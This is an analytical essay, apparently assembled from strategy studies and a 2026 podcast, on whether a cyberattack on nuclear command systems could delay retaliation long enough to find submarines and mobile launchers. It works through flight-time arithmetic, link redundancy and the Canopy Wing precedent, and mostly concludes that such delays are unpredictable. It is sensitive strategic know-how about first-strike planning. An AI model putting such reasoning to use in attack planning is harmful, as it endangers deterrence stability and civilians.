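# Would delaying an adversary's nuclear response give time to find its submarines and mobile launchers?

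## The argument, and the forces and command systems it concerns

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation. After a nuclear attack, a state must still have weapons and be able to fire them, or its enemies have much less reason to hold back. Strategists call these remaining weapons the second-strike force, and the nuclear powers protect much of theirs by hiding it in submarines at sea or on trucks on land. In recent years, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether AI could undo that protection. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast posted in March 2026 that a cyberattack on a state's nuclear command system "potentially buys time in coordination with everything else you have to do". During the delay, the attacker might track the other side's submarines and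 road-mobile launchers.

Winter-Levy was not predicting that this would work. He and his fellow interviewee Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, think AI will probably leave nuclear deterrence intact (80000_Hours, 2026). Their main reservation is about how fast AI might advance. Windows of vulnerability can open whenever one state's AI advances faster than its rivals adapt, even at a moderate pace, and a leap from below human ability to well above it within weeks or months would make the problem worse.

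Winter-Levy made the remark about time as a kind of fallback, after the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that a cyberattack could not be decisive against a command system with enough digital and analogue backups. He agreed that there would be backups, but said an attack might still cause a delay. He did not say how long the delay might be, and went straight on to discuss the different frequencies and software that states use to make their systems hard to disrupt.

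Other writers have come close to the same idea. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is much more worried than Winter-Levy and Lalwani. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) doubts that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but thinks attackers could use software flaws discovered by AI to "confuse, delay, or reduce confidence" in such a system. (Launch on warning, or launch under attack, means firing after warning of incoming missiles but before they land.) In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider a delay caused by assassinating the US president. As far as the public knows, only the president can order a US nuclear launch, so an assassination might weaken the country's ability to respond until it was clear who had taken over. Goldstein and Salib remain unsure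 whether even very advanced AI could nullify deterrence.

### How the weapons survive

Long-range nuclear missiles sit in silos, on submarines or on vehicles. (Bombers also carry nuclear weapons, but they play little part in this argument.)

A silo is a hardened shaft in the ground at a known location. To destroy it, an attacker has to land a warhead almost directly on it. Pimpale points out that silo missiles also have the fastest reaction time of any nuclear launcher and the communications that are hardest to disrupt. They may therefore be launched before the attacking warheads arrive. But Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that one incoming missile with several independently aimed warheads can threaten up to ten silos. In a crisis, leaders may feel pressed to fire their silo missiles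 before they lose them.

A missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear ballistic missiles. It is built to be quiet and can stay submerged for months, and radar is of little use against it because seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation. A mobile launcher (TEL, for transporter erector launcher) is a heavy vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. Its crew can park it under netting, under a bridge or in a tunnel, then move it at night or under thick cloud.

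The hidden forces are submarines at sea and mobile launchers in the field. Armour gives them little protection, and they are easier to destroy than a silo once an attacker knows where they are, so their safety depends on staying hidden. Extra time might help an attacker find them.

The five countries that have had nuclear weapons longest have chosen quite different forces. The table gives their launchers and submarines as of January 2026, from Kristensen and Korda's estimates.

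| State | Missiles in silos | Mobile launchers | Missile submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400 | none | 14 |
| Russia | part of a land-based force of 324 | part of the same 324 | 13 |
| China | about 340 silos | about 130 of intercontinental range, plus 300 of shorter range | 6 |
| United Kingdom | none | none | 4 |
| France | none | none | 4 |

Counts of China's silos and launchers may overstate its nuclear force. The US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, so many of the silos may be empty. Only about a third of China's shorter-range launchers have a nuclear role. Britain relies only on submarines, while France has submarines and about 50 aircraft. The United States has no mobile launchers because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not accept nuclear missiles being driven around their cities.

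By April 2026, India had three missile submarines in service and 88 launchers for land-based missiles. Pakistan has 126 land-based launchers and no missile submarine. North Korea has flight-tested submarine missiles, but Kristensen and Korda think none is operational. Israel's submarines are diesel-electric and would carry cruise missiles.

Only some of a country's nuclear-armed submarines are hidden at sea at any given time. Britain always keeps at least one of its four at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard. Roughly two of Russia's 13 are in refit at any moment, and about two of America's 14 are in long-term maintenance. China's submarines patrol almost continuously, but most of the country's 620 or so warheads are in storage, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that perhaps 34 are with operational forces. A surprise attack would therefore catch many weapons in ports, garrisons and depots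 whose locations the attacker already knows. After some weeks of crisis, more submarines would be at sea and the mobile launchers would be dispersed, so the attacker would have far more to look for.

### What a command system does

A state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links it uses to detect an attack, decide what to do and send orders. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American one comprises more than 150 separate systems. They include infrared satellites that detect the flare of a missile launch, ground-based radars, detectors of nuclear explosions, and fixed and mobile command centres.

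US doctrine divides the work of nuclear command into five functions, which Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sets out: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Management and planning go on every day in peacetime. Retaliation runs through the rest, and for the purpose of thinking about delay it is easier to follow the order itself:

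- **Warning.** Sensors report an attack, and officers judge whether the report is real.
- **Decision.** The leader, or a successor, chooses whether and how to respond.
- **Authentication.** Codes or similar checks show that the order comes from someone entitled to give it.
- **Transmission.** The order goes out over several kinds of link to silos, vehicles and submarines.
- **Execution.** Crews carry it out.

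Trouble at any of these steps can slow retaliation, though by different amounts and not for every weapon. A state that loses its radars will still learn of the attack when the first warheads explode. A state that loses its leader has to establish who is now in charge. A submarine that misses one message may receive the next. Even without disruption, a decision can take from a few minutes, under launch on warning, to days or weeks, according to Shanahan. From here on, "delay" means only the time that disruption of the command system adds between an attack and the retaliatory launch.

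### Where delay fits

Lalwani listed three ways to undermine a rival's second strike. A state could destroy the entire arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the command system, so that the surviving weapons never receive an order. Or it could build missile defences good enough that the rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. The paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats attacking command systems and locating hidden weapons as separate threats to deterrence.

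An attacker who only strikes the weapons, or only disables the command system, has to succeed almost completely. A strike on the weapons has to hit every submarine and mobile launcher at nearly the same time, because any crews it misses will soon know that a war has begun. An attack on the command system leaves the weapons intact, so the disruption has to last, because a submarine with months of food aboard can retaliate whenever contact returns.

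The delay argument combines an attack on the command system with a search for hidden forces, and it appeals because each seems to make the other easier. If the command system is down for some hours, the attacker can use that time to find and destroy what it missed, so it does not have to hit everything at once. Nor does it have to disable the command system permanently, since it is destroying the hidden forces in the meantime. But the attacker must now succeed at two very hard tasks, and must destroy those forces before the command system recovers. Missile defence is used only at the end, against whatever the other side still manages to launch.

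Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. **Disruption produces a delay that the attacker can count on.** The attacker needs to know beforehand roughly how long the delay will last, since the search and the strikes have to fit inside it.
2. **Nuclear forces do not retaliate while orders are missing.** If crews or subordinate commanders can act without the capital, silence may not stop them, and it could be the very thing that prompts them to fire.
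3. **The delay is long enough to find hidden forces faster than they can hide again.** An old position loses its value quickly. Once a launcher drives away from the place where a satellite saw it, it could be anywhere within an area that keeps growing.
4. **The attacker can destroy what it finds before command recovers.** Weapons take time to arrive, and the target must still be within their reach when they do.
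5. **What is left is too little to deter.** The attacker's leaders must look at the weapons they expect to miss and judge the retaliation bearable.

The list omits silos because their locations are already known. An attacker would still have to destroy them quickly or keep them from firing. Pimpale includes them among six requirements for a successful first strike, along with the nuclear taboo, which is leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. He argues that cost, not physics, has kept these requirements out of reach, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. Cheaper hardware would mostly support premises 3 and 4, where more satellites and underwater drones would help. It would do much less for premise 2, which depends on the orders the other side has given its crews.

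The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If the premises were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, all five would hold about 59 per cent of the time; at 80 per cent each, about 33 per cent. They are not really independent, which makes the argument somewhat stronger. A state with a large enough lead in AI to break into a rival's command system would probably also be better than anyone else at picking submarines and trucks out of sensor data. But this correlation cannot make up for a premise that is weak for some other reason.

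### A strong version and a weak one

People can mean two different things when they say that a delay would be useful. The strong version is that it makes a disarming strike possible, meaning a first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate meaningfully. This requires all five premises to hold for nearly the whole hidden force at once. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a state could reach such a point, partly because it would have to fire hundreds, possibly thousands, of nuclear weapons according to a plan it could never rehearse.

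In the weak version of the argument, the delay lets the attacker find one more submarine, or a few more launchers, than it otherwise would, so retaliation is somewhat smaller. This version requires the first four premises to hold only in part, and it does not require the fifth. Winter-Levy writes that buying time "may be helpful", which commits him only to this version. Whether a smaller retaliation is worth having is the subject of a long-running dispute over damage limitation, the policy of destroying part of an enemy's nuclear force to weaken its retaliation.

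It is easy to confuse the weak version with the strong one. If a six-hour disruption let an attacker find one of five submarines at sea, the weak version would be true, but the other four submarines could still fire. Evidence that AI improves the search, or that a command system has flaws, usually supports the weak version directly, but it supports the strong version only if the improvement is close to total.

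Governments may still react to the strong version of the argument without being convinced of it. Shanahan warns that if a rival could reliably locate submarines and mobile launchers, a state might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and the incentive to strike first would grow. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, expects the states with the least confidence in their second-strike forces to be the most likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed.

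## What a delay is, and which weapons it matters for

Suppose a state would retaliate six hours after an attack if its command system were working, and eight hours after if the system were disrupted. The delay is two hours, because the state would have spent the first six anyway finding out what had happened and deciding what to do. The attacker can use those six hours too, but it would have had them without the disruption.

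Disruption can therefore do a lot of damage without causing any delay. If a state's radio links fail for an hour while its leader is deliberating, but work again by the time the leader decides, the order goes out no later than it would have otherwise.

Delay is easy to confuse with other effects of attacking a command system. Prevention means no order is ever sent. Decapitation means nobody is left to give one. Degradation means retaliation still comes but is smaller or less coordinated than it would have been.

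In practice these overlap. If a successor takes over, killing a leader causes only a delay. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for the Pentagon, point out that US law fixes the line of succession so that someone can always legitimately give the order. That person still has to learn of the president's death and contact the military. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an earlier and longer essay than the one discussed above, estimates that switching to a backup leadership would probably take more than 30 minutes.

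A delay can also prevent some weapons from being launched. If a missile would have left its silo two minutes before a warhead arrived, and disruption delays it by three minutes, the warhead arrives while the missile is still in the silo.

### Where the time can go

According to the US Congressional Research Service, long-range missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes. Missiles from submarines closer to the coast might take half that. Pimpale gives a flight time of 10 minutes for a submarine missile that travels 2,000 km on a low, flat path.

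Late warning is the first possible source of delay. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of how the United States would launch its nuclear weapons, satellites should detect a launch almost at once, and ground radars should pick up the missiles roughly 10 minutes later. If the satellites failed, the warning might come 10 minutes late. If the radars failed too, the first explosions would still reveal the attack, so the warning can be about half an hour late at most.

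Next, officers have to assess the warning. Chambers and colleagues explain that two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, must agree before officers treat a launch as a viable threat to the United States. Machines do some of this work, but Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that people still interpret the readings and judge whether the threat is genuine. They have good reason to be careful. In 1979 a test scenario in the warning system looked like a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false alarm. Officers recognised both errors before a president had to decide anything. But this care takes time, and it would take more if the sensors contradicted each other.

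Consultation can be slow as well. Officers have to connect the president to a conference with advisers, who may be anywhere. The president can order a launch without anyone's agreement, so a missing defence secretary need not delay it, though a missing president would. Chambers and colleagues also think leaders would go back and forth between working out what had happened and working out what to do about it, rather than moving straight from warning to launch, as is usually assumed. In their view, leaders might well decide not to launch. With only minutes, leaders could do little of this deliberation, but with hours, it could take up most of the time.

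In the last step, the Pentagon's command centre turns the president's decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which Knight-Boyle thinks it could send within a minute. Hays notes in *On the Precipice* (2026), a study of the American command system, that the message goes out over several links at once. They include satellites and aircraft that trail long antennas to send very low frequency signals to submarines under water. If an attack destroyed the Pentagon's centre, airborne command posts could take over, and one type of aircraft can launch the silo missiles itself.

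Trouble with the warning sensors, then, delays a response by only minutes. A delay of several hours would have to come from a problem that persists after the explosions, such as missing leaders, broken communication links or doubt about who attacked.

### How long the leader has

Estimates vary of the time an American president would have to decide on a launch. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate less than 10 minutes. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, once officers have ruled out a false alarm and left enough time to launch the missiles. Elsewhere, Lewis gives the launch process as 2 minutes for silo missiles and 12 for submarine missiles, which leaves at most 28 and 18 minutes, respectively, for warning and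 decision together. The estimates probably differ mainly in the time allowed for assessing the warning.

All of them assume that the president wants to launch under attack, before the warheads land. The alternative is to ride out the attack, which means absorbing it and deciding afterwards whether to retaliate. (Usage varies. Hays reserves "launch under attack" for a launch after the first explosions, while Chambers and colleagues prefer "employ before destruction".)

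The United States can retaliate on warning of an attack or wait until warheads have detonated. Blair (2007) described the American and Russian command systems as geared to launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues, however, report that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on that option. Pimpale quotes a White House official who said in 1997 that the policy was to confirm an attack "with actual detonations before retaliating". These accounts are compatible because a government can build a system that allows a very fast launch and still hope never to use it that way. Hays adds that the United States deliberately keeps its intentions vague. An attacker would therefore have to allow for a launch under attack even if it thought one unlikely.

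A country that instead rides out an attack before retaliating needs a command system that survives well enough to carry the order afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear command states that the American system must operate during and after an attack.

American silo missiles also take just under 30 minutes to reach Russia, but geography gives Russia's leaders less time to confirm a warning. Pimpale explains that the Soviet Union had no territory near the American missile fields for radars, so radar confirmation would have come too late for a launch before impact. Partly for this reason, Soviet planners relied more on riding out an attack. They also had mobile launchers and believed that American missiles in the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy all the Soviet silos. Russia now has full radar coverage and six of a planned ten warning satellites,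 and in 2024 it announced a policy that may permit a launch on warning. Pimpale is unsure whether Russia would act on that policy.

China's warning system is newer. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported the Pentagon's assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. The Pentagon calls China's posture "early-warning counterstrike", which is much like launch on warning. It is far less clear how long China's leaders would then need to decide. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, thinks China is unlikely to have automated its retaliation, so people would still have to make the decision. Since most Chinese warheads are in storage, many could not be launched within half an hour however quickly the leaders acted.

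### What a few minutes do to a silo

A made-up example shows how a short delay can matter a great deal. Russia fires silo missiles at American silos, and they take 30 minutes to arrive. The president joins the conference 12 minutes after the launch and takes eight minutes to decide. The order reaches the crews one minute later. By Knight-Boyle's figures, the American silo missiles leave two minutes after the crews receive the order, and the submarine missiles are ready after 15 minutes. The table compares this response with one delayed 10 minutes by disruption.

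| Event | Minutes after Russian launch, no disruption | With a 10-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 0 | 0 |
| Radars detect the missiles | 10 | 10 |
| President gives the order | 20 | 30 |
| Crews receive it | 21 | 31 |
| American silo missiles leave | 23 | 33 |
| Russian warheads reach the silos | 30 | 30 |
| American submarine missiles are ready | 36 | 46 |

The silo missiles launch with seven minutes to spare without the disruption, but three minutes too late with it. The submarine missiles launch after the 30-minute mark in both cases, but that does not matter, because no Russian warhead is heading for the submarines at sea.

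The general rule is simple. Let L be the time at which a missile would have left its silo without disruption, D the delay, and F the flight time of the attacking missile. The missile escapes only if L + D is less than F. Here L is 23 and F is 30, so a delay of eight minutes is already enough to trap it. A delay of eight hours would do no more, since the silo is gone after the first half hour. (In a real attack the warheads would not all land in the same minute, so the cut-off would be less sharp.)

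Even against silos, a delay helps the attacker only if the victim would otherwise have launched in time. If the attack came from submarine-launched missiles with a flight time of 15 minutes, the silo missiles in the example would launch eight minutes too late even without any disruption. To save them, the president would have to give the order by minute 12, immediately on joining the conference.

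For this purpose, a target is fixed if the attacker knows where it will be when the weapon arrives, so submarines in port and launchers in garrison are as fixed as silos as long as they stay there. A launcher's crew can escape by driving away, so a disruption that delays the order to scatter can be as harmful as one that delays the order to fire. At 40 km an hour, a launcher that leaves 10 minutes before impact can get nearly 7 km away, but one that leaves two minutes before can get little more than 1 km away. A submarine being refitted could not leave within half an hour anyway, so the delay makes no difference to it.

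Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime. Once the launchers leave garrison, the rule about flight times no longer applies to them.

### Why hidden forces can wait

For a hidden weapon, the deadline is the moment the attacker finds and destroys it. Nobody can calculate that moment from a missile's flight time, and it may never come. The crew of a missile submarine on patrol has no reason to fire at minute 29 rather than minute 31, or on the first day rather than the second, unless someone is closing in on it.

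Chambers and colleagues expect the pressure on the United States to "employ before destruction" to apply mainly to its silo missiles, which cannot move. Bombers could fly to other bases if the warning came early enough, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find and can take countermeasures if threatened. The Congressional Research Service says the president could choose to delay the response because submarines and bombers might survive.

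Suppose a state always rides out an attack and normally retaliates six hours after it begins. An attacker disrupts the state's command system and delays the retaliation by one hour. The delay doesn't change how many silos, submarines in port and launchers in garrison survive, because the attacker's warheads destroyed whatever they could of these in the first half hour. The submarines at sea and the launchers in the field fire after seven hours instead of six. Unless the attacker uses the extra hour to find and destroy some of them, it suffers the same retaliation an hour later.

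The attacker might find a submarine during the delay, depending on how fast it can search, but disrupting the command system does not speed up the search. The victim's own decision to wait has also already given the attacker six hours. If the attacker could not find the submarines in that time, it needs a specific reason to expect success in the seventh hour. A government that plans to ride out an attack has presumably considered this, since its plan depends on hidden forces being able to wait.

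Minutes can still matter indirectly to a submarine at sea, because the leaders who command it may be at a fixed target. If a late warning leaves the president in the White House when the warheads arrive, the submarine may wait much longer for an order. Chambers and colleagues regard an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time, and extra minutes of warning would improve the president's chances of escaping. A delay of a few minutes at the start could therefore become a delay of hours, but the attacker would still have to find the submarine in that time.

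"Buying time" can therefore mean holding up a launch long enough to destroy weapons at known locations, which may take only minutes, or keeping hidden forces from firing while the attacker looks for them. Pimpale mostly means the first, and he calls the defeat of launch on warning "necessary rather than sufficient" for a disarming strike because the attacker must still deal with the forces that survive. Winter-Levy suggested the second. A convincing demonstration that hackers could confuse a warning centre for 10 minutes would be alarming for a country that relies on silos, but submarines could still be at sea and able to fire the next day.

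## Whether an attacker can count on a delay of known length

The delay argument assumes that an attack on a command system would hold up retaliation for a time the attacker could predict. An attack might plausibly cause some delay, as American officials believed for most of the Cold War. *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr 2012) introduces a once top-secret history of American nuclear communications from 1950 to 1981, which historians of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote for internal use. The history mostly reports problems with those communications.

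In 1960 Pentagon evaluators called the U.S. command system "fragmented, inelastic, fragile". In 1971 they found that a small part of the Soviet arsenal could disable it. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said that a president who was in Washington when an attack began could command the forces until the missiles arrived or try to escape and survive, "but not both". In 1981 the Joint Chiefs studied a Soviet attack that struck communications first, and rated the chance of carrying out a launch under attack as "low" for bombers, silo missiles and submarines.

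Some of this worry became public at about the same time. John Steinbruner, who had co-written a secret Pentagon history of the arms race, warned that a fairly small attack could decapitate the American command system. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun. According to a 1980 newspaper report, *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*, the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London thought leaders would probably lose full control "once a nuclear exchange had escalated beyond 50 to 100 nuclear detonations". Blair's *Strategic Command and Control* reviewed three decades of attempts to improve the system, including backup channels, and found it still vulnerable.

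But a government that has lost control of a war may still be able to retaliate. Even if it cannot tell which of its cities have been hit, or match its response to the damage, it may be able to send a short order to fire. Ball and the London institute were mainly concerned with loss of control.

The physicist Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, pointed out in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985) that a missile from a submarine near the coast could reach the president's command aircraft on its runway within 10 minutes. The crew needed several minutes to get airborne. But the Air Force had kept another command aircraft, with a general aboard, in the air at all times since 1961. Carter also thought that land-based transmitters for submarines would not last long in a nuclear war, and that the Navy would rely on relay aircraft instead. In any case, submarines that could survive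 had no great need for fast communications.

These sources show that well-informed Americans thought a Soviet attack could badly disrupt their command system, mainly by setting off nuclear weapons. They are much less informative about how long the disruption would last. The Joint Chiefs' 1981 finding is about launch under attack, a plan that a delay of minutes is enough to ruin. None of the official findings Burr quotes gives the number of hours before orders would flow again. Burr also asks whether the fears were exaggerated, since little is known about actual Soviet targeting plans. The history stops in 1981, just as the Reagan administration was starting to spend heavily on improvements. The administration's 1983 budget included more than $14 billion for command and communications.

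### Canopy Wing

Soviet officers had the same fear about their own system. The CIA (1975) cites a Soviet general who wrote in 1961 that an American surprise attack would aim partly at "disorganizing control". This is evidence of what the Soviets expected, not necessarily of what the Americans planned.

The best-known American programme of this kind is Canopy Wing, from the early 1980s. Much of what the public knows about it comes from East German intelligence. According to Adamfoxie's *A Young, Lonesome, Gay US Airman* (2013), a blog's copy of a news profile, Jeffrey Carney, an American airman who spied for East Germany, revealed the programme. According to Gartzke and Lindsay's *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), the documents reportedly said that the United States would block Soviet communications immediately before an attack, destroy command centres, and confuse Soviet forces with false orders.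 The stated purpose of the blocking was to make a counterattack impossible.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because Green and Long (2017) write in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* only that the United States "allegedly" developed the programme. Accounts also differ on what it targeted. Green and Long include the control of Soviet strategic nuclear forces, while the profile of Carney mentions only front-line troops. Neither source gives evidence that the plan would have worked.

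If the reports are accurate, though, Canopy Wing is a close historical precedent for the delay argument. Gartzke and Lindsay think it unlikely that anyone seriously planned to disable Soviet command without also striking Soviet nuclear forces, because "a blinded adversary would eventually see again". Expecting an attack, it would then hurry to restore its ability to launch, and the repairs would make much of the attacker's intelligence about the system worthless. The United States would therefore have had one chance, and would have had to use it for a massive attack.

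Canopy Wing may have been usable for only a few years. Green and Long believe the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily once they knew about them, and may have done so for their strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. The Americans might not have known when the programme stopped being usable.

### Why the premise might be stronger today

American command systems have aged since then. In 2015 Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded US nuclear forces, told Congress that the systems still did their job but that "risk to mission success is increasing" as parts grew older. Gartzke and Lindsay quote Haney alongside an official audit from the same year, which found that known gaps remained. They expect other nuclear powers to have similar or worse problems, and think newcomers such as North Korea may be easier targets than the United States.

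Replacing old equipment brings a different risk. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, note that an operating system now contains tens of millions of lines of code. Software of that size has flaws, and computers control nearly everything, so there are more ways to interfere with a device remotely. Lindsay (2019) sees the same trend in nuclear command, which increasingly uses digital technology for efficiency and reliability. He thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to attack such systems, but that the difficulty of gaining remote access and secret control "cannot be overstated".

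The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are another reason to take the premise seriously. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that if such a failure can happen by mistake, it is at least technically possible to cause one on purpose. But officers caught both errors, so the alarms are also evidence that people can correct such failures quickly.

Some equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Carter described a plan to put detectors of nuclear explosions on GPS satellites, which ordinary troops use to navigate. Sharing equipment saves money, but it gives an enemy in a conventional war a reason to attack something that nuclear commanders also rely on. It can also connect more people and machines to the nuclear system, which creates more places where a problem can begin.

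AI is the newest part of the case. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyber operations are the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command system, and the hardest to assess. He is almost certain that nuclear networks contain flaws. AI models are now very good at finding flaws in software and can review far more code than human experts can.

Governments and AI companies test these skills in a model by using software or networks that the testers can inspect. A model that does well can find and use a flaw or, in a test of defence, repair one. But nobody can run such a test on a rival's nuclear command system, and a model's success at breaking into a network does not measure how many hours the network would stay down.

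Defenders can also use AI, and they can examine their own code at leisure, while an attacker may have to guess what software the other side is running. But finding a flaw helps defenders only if they can fix it, and fixing software may be slow in a system that nobody dares to switch off. Winter-Levy regards it as an open question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

### Many ways to send one message

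To delay an order, an attacker has to stop it on every route it could take. States vary the frequencies and software of their links to make this harder, and Winter-Levy adds that some parts may not be digital at all. A flaw that disables one link may therefore not affect another.

Carter explains why engineers want different kinds of links, not just more links. Nuclear explosions can cut telephone lines and disrupt satellite signals and high-frequency radio, but very low frequencies would still carry over long distances. Sending at these frequencies takes an antenna several miles long and is very slow, but it is good enough for a launch order of about 150 characters. One proposal was to tape the president's order and fire the recorder into space on a rocket, high enough to broadcast to the forces below.

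The effect on the delay is easy to write down. Suppose an order can travel by any of *n* links, and an attack puts them out of action for times T₁, T₂ and so on up to Tₙ. The order gets through when the first link recovers, so the outage lasts only as long as the shortest of these times:

outage = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

If each link has a 95 per cent chance of staying down for six hours, and the links fail and recover independently, the chance that all of them stay down is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent, with eight links. With 20 links, it is about 36 per cent, so the attacker would probably fail to keep them all down despite being very good at disabling each one.

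Real links are not independent, which helps the attacker. One high-altitude explosion might disturb several of them, and two that seem separate might share a power supply or software. The attacker also needs to block only one stage of the process. If everyone who could give the order is dead or out of contact, no order will be sent, however many radios are working. This is why the Defense Science Board's finding about the president was so troubling.

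States therefore try to keep leaders alive and in touch. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit by a large nuclear weapon, according to Lalwani. Time's *Living with Mega Death*, an article from the Brezhnev era, put the number of underground command posts in Moscow at about 75. AI does not reduce the protection that rock provides. But Carter warns that leaders in a bunker are helpless without communications, codes and trained staff. A president aboard a command aircraft could not wait long to make a decision unless the aircraft could refuel in the air or had somewhere to land.

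Newer technology may make a long outage less likely. Fetter and Sankaran expect states to replace a few large communication and warning satellites in high orbits with many small ones in low orbits. An attacker would have to destroy many of them to break the network. SpaceX, for example, had more than 5,800 working Starlink satellites by April 2024. But if the satellites all ran the same software, a single flaw might affect all of them, so a large constellation cannot fully replace links of different kinds.

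### Getting in, staying in and keeping quiet

An attacker can predict a delay more easily by physically destroying equipment, because a destroyed transmitter stays out of action. Interfering with software is less reliable, because engineers may restart the system or switch to something else. It also takes more preparation. Winter-Levy thinks an attacker would probably need to gain lasting access to the other side's networks well before the attack. The longer the attacker has access, the more time the defenders have to notice.

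An attacker would usually lose its advantage once the rival discovered the way in. Stuxnet, the American operation against Iran's nuclear fuel programme, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but within weeks of its discovery engineers had patched the flaws it used. Gartzke and Lindsay use Stuxnet to show that cyber operations depend on secrecy in a way that nuclear weapons do not. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because knowing about a missile did not help an enemy stop it. If a state describes a hidden way into its rival's command system in enough detail to be believed, it has probably also told the rival what to repair.

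Such a capability is therefore of little use for coercion. If the attacker keeps it secret, the rival may stand firm in a crisis because it wrongly believes its retaliation is assured. If the attacker only hints at it, the rival may suspect a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call cyber operations better for "winning than warning", and regard a secret attack on nuclear command as especially dangerous for this reason, since both sides could enter a crisis believing they had the advantage.

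There are exceptions. Gartzke and Lindsay allow that the weaknesses some attacks exploit may be too hard to repair in the time available, so the attacker could reveal those attacks and still use them. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviets know in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked while misleading them about how. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, they qualify the usual view that states have little reason to signal secret capabilities. But they give Canopy Wing as an example of a capability worth hiding completely, because it was very valuable and easy to counter.

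Secrecy also makes it harder for the attacker's own leaders to judge their capabilities. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many players may not know the details of secret programmes. The organisers ask them to trust that the capability exists and will work, and one American participant called it "magic pixie dust". A president deciding on a first strike would have more information than these players, but very few advisers might be able to question the claim.

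### No dress rehearsal

An attacker cannot disable a rival's nuclear command system in peacetime to measure how long it takes to recover. It can practise many other parts of a war, such as following the rival's submarines or firing test missiles. But as Winter-Levy points out, a test on the command system might look like the beginning of a first strike. It would also reveal the flaw the attacker planned to exploit.

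The attacker would have to practise on a model of the system instead, in software or with real equipment. The model could only be as accurate as the attacker's intelligence. It might reproduce a known radio and its software very well but leave out a backup that the attacker's spies had missed. The staff who operate the real system are even harder to copy. One of them may know an unofficial way to contact a submarine base, or may have practised for exactly this failure.

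The system could also change between the rehearsal and the attack. Gartzke and Lindsay stress that success depends on the hardware, software and working practices in use at the time. In a crisis, the state would probably send more command aircraft into the air, as Carter expected the United States to do, move some of its leaders and put extra staff on duty. An attacker that has spent years studying the peacetime system might then face one it has never seen in operation.

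AI could help by building better models of the adversary's command system and testing a plan against many variations, including ones that human planners would not think of. But even if the plan works in a thousand plausible versions, all of them may lack a backup link that intelligence has missed.

### Some delay, or at least four hours?

An attack on a command system could easily cause some delay. But to plan a search and a strike around that delay, the attacker needs to know its minimum length beforehand, not just its average length.

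As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an attack would delay retaliation by between zero and 12 hours, with every length in that range equally likely. The delay then lasts at least *t* hours with probability 1 − *t*/12. The average delay is six hours, but a plan that needs four hours has a one in three chance of running out of time. The table gives the longest delay the attacker could count on at different levels of confidence.

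| Confidence the attacker wants | Delay it can count on |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 6 hours |
| 80 per cent | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 95 per cent | 36 minutes |
| 99 per cent | about 7 minutes |

An attacker that accepts only a 1 per cent risk of failure at this step can therefore count on about seven minutes of a delay that averages six hours. That might be enough time to hit some missiles in their silos, but it is very little time to find a submarine.

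A real attacker would be worse off, because it would not know the range or the probabilities and would have to estimate them from the models it had practised on. Using AI to find more flaws would probably raise the average delay, but it would raise the minimum only if it also ruled out lucky, quick recoveries. Carter, who was worried that the defender could not be sure of retaliating, thought some uncertainty about nuclear war would remain however good the equipment and training were. That uncertainty is also a problem for an attacker who needs a guaranteed delay.

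The attacker might disrupt the system first and strike only if the disruption seemed to work. It would then know that the links had gone quiet, but not whether they would come back in 10 minutes or 10 hours, and the disruption would have warned the other side.

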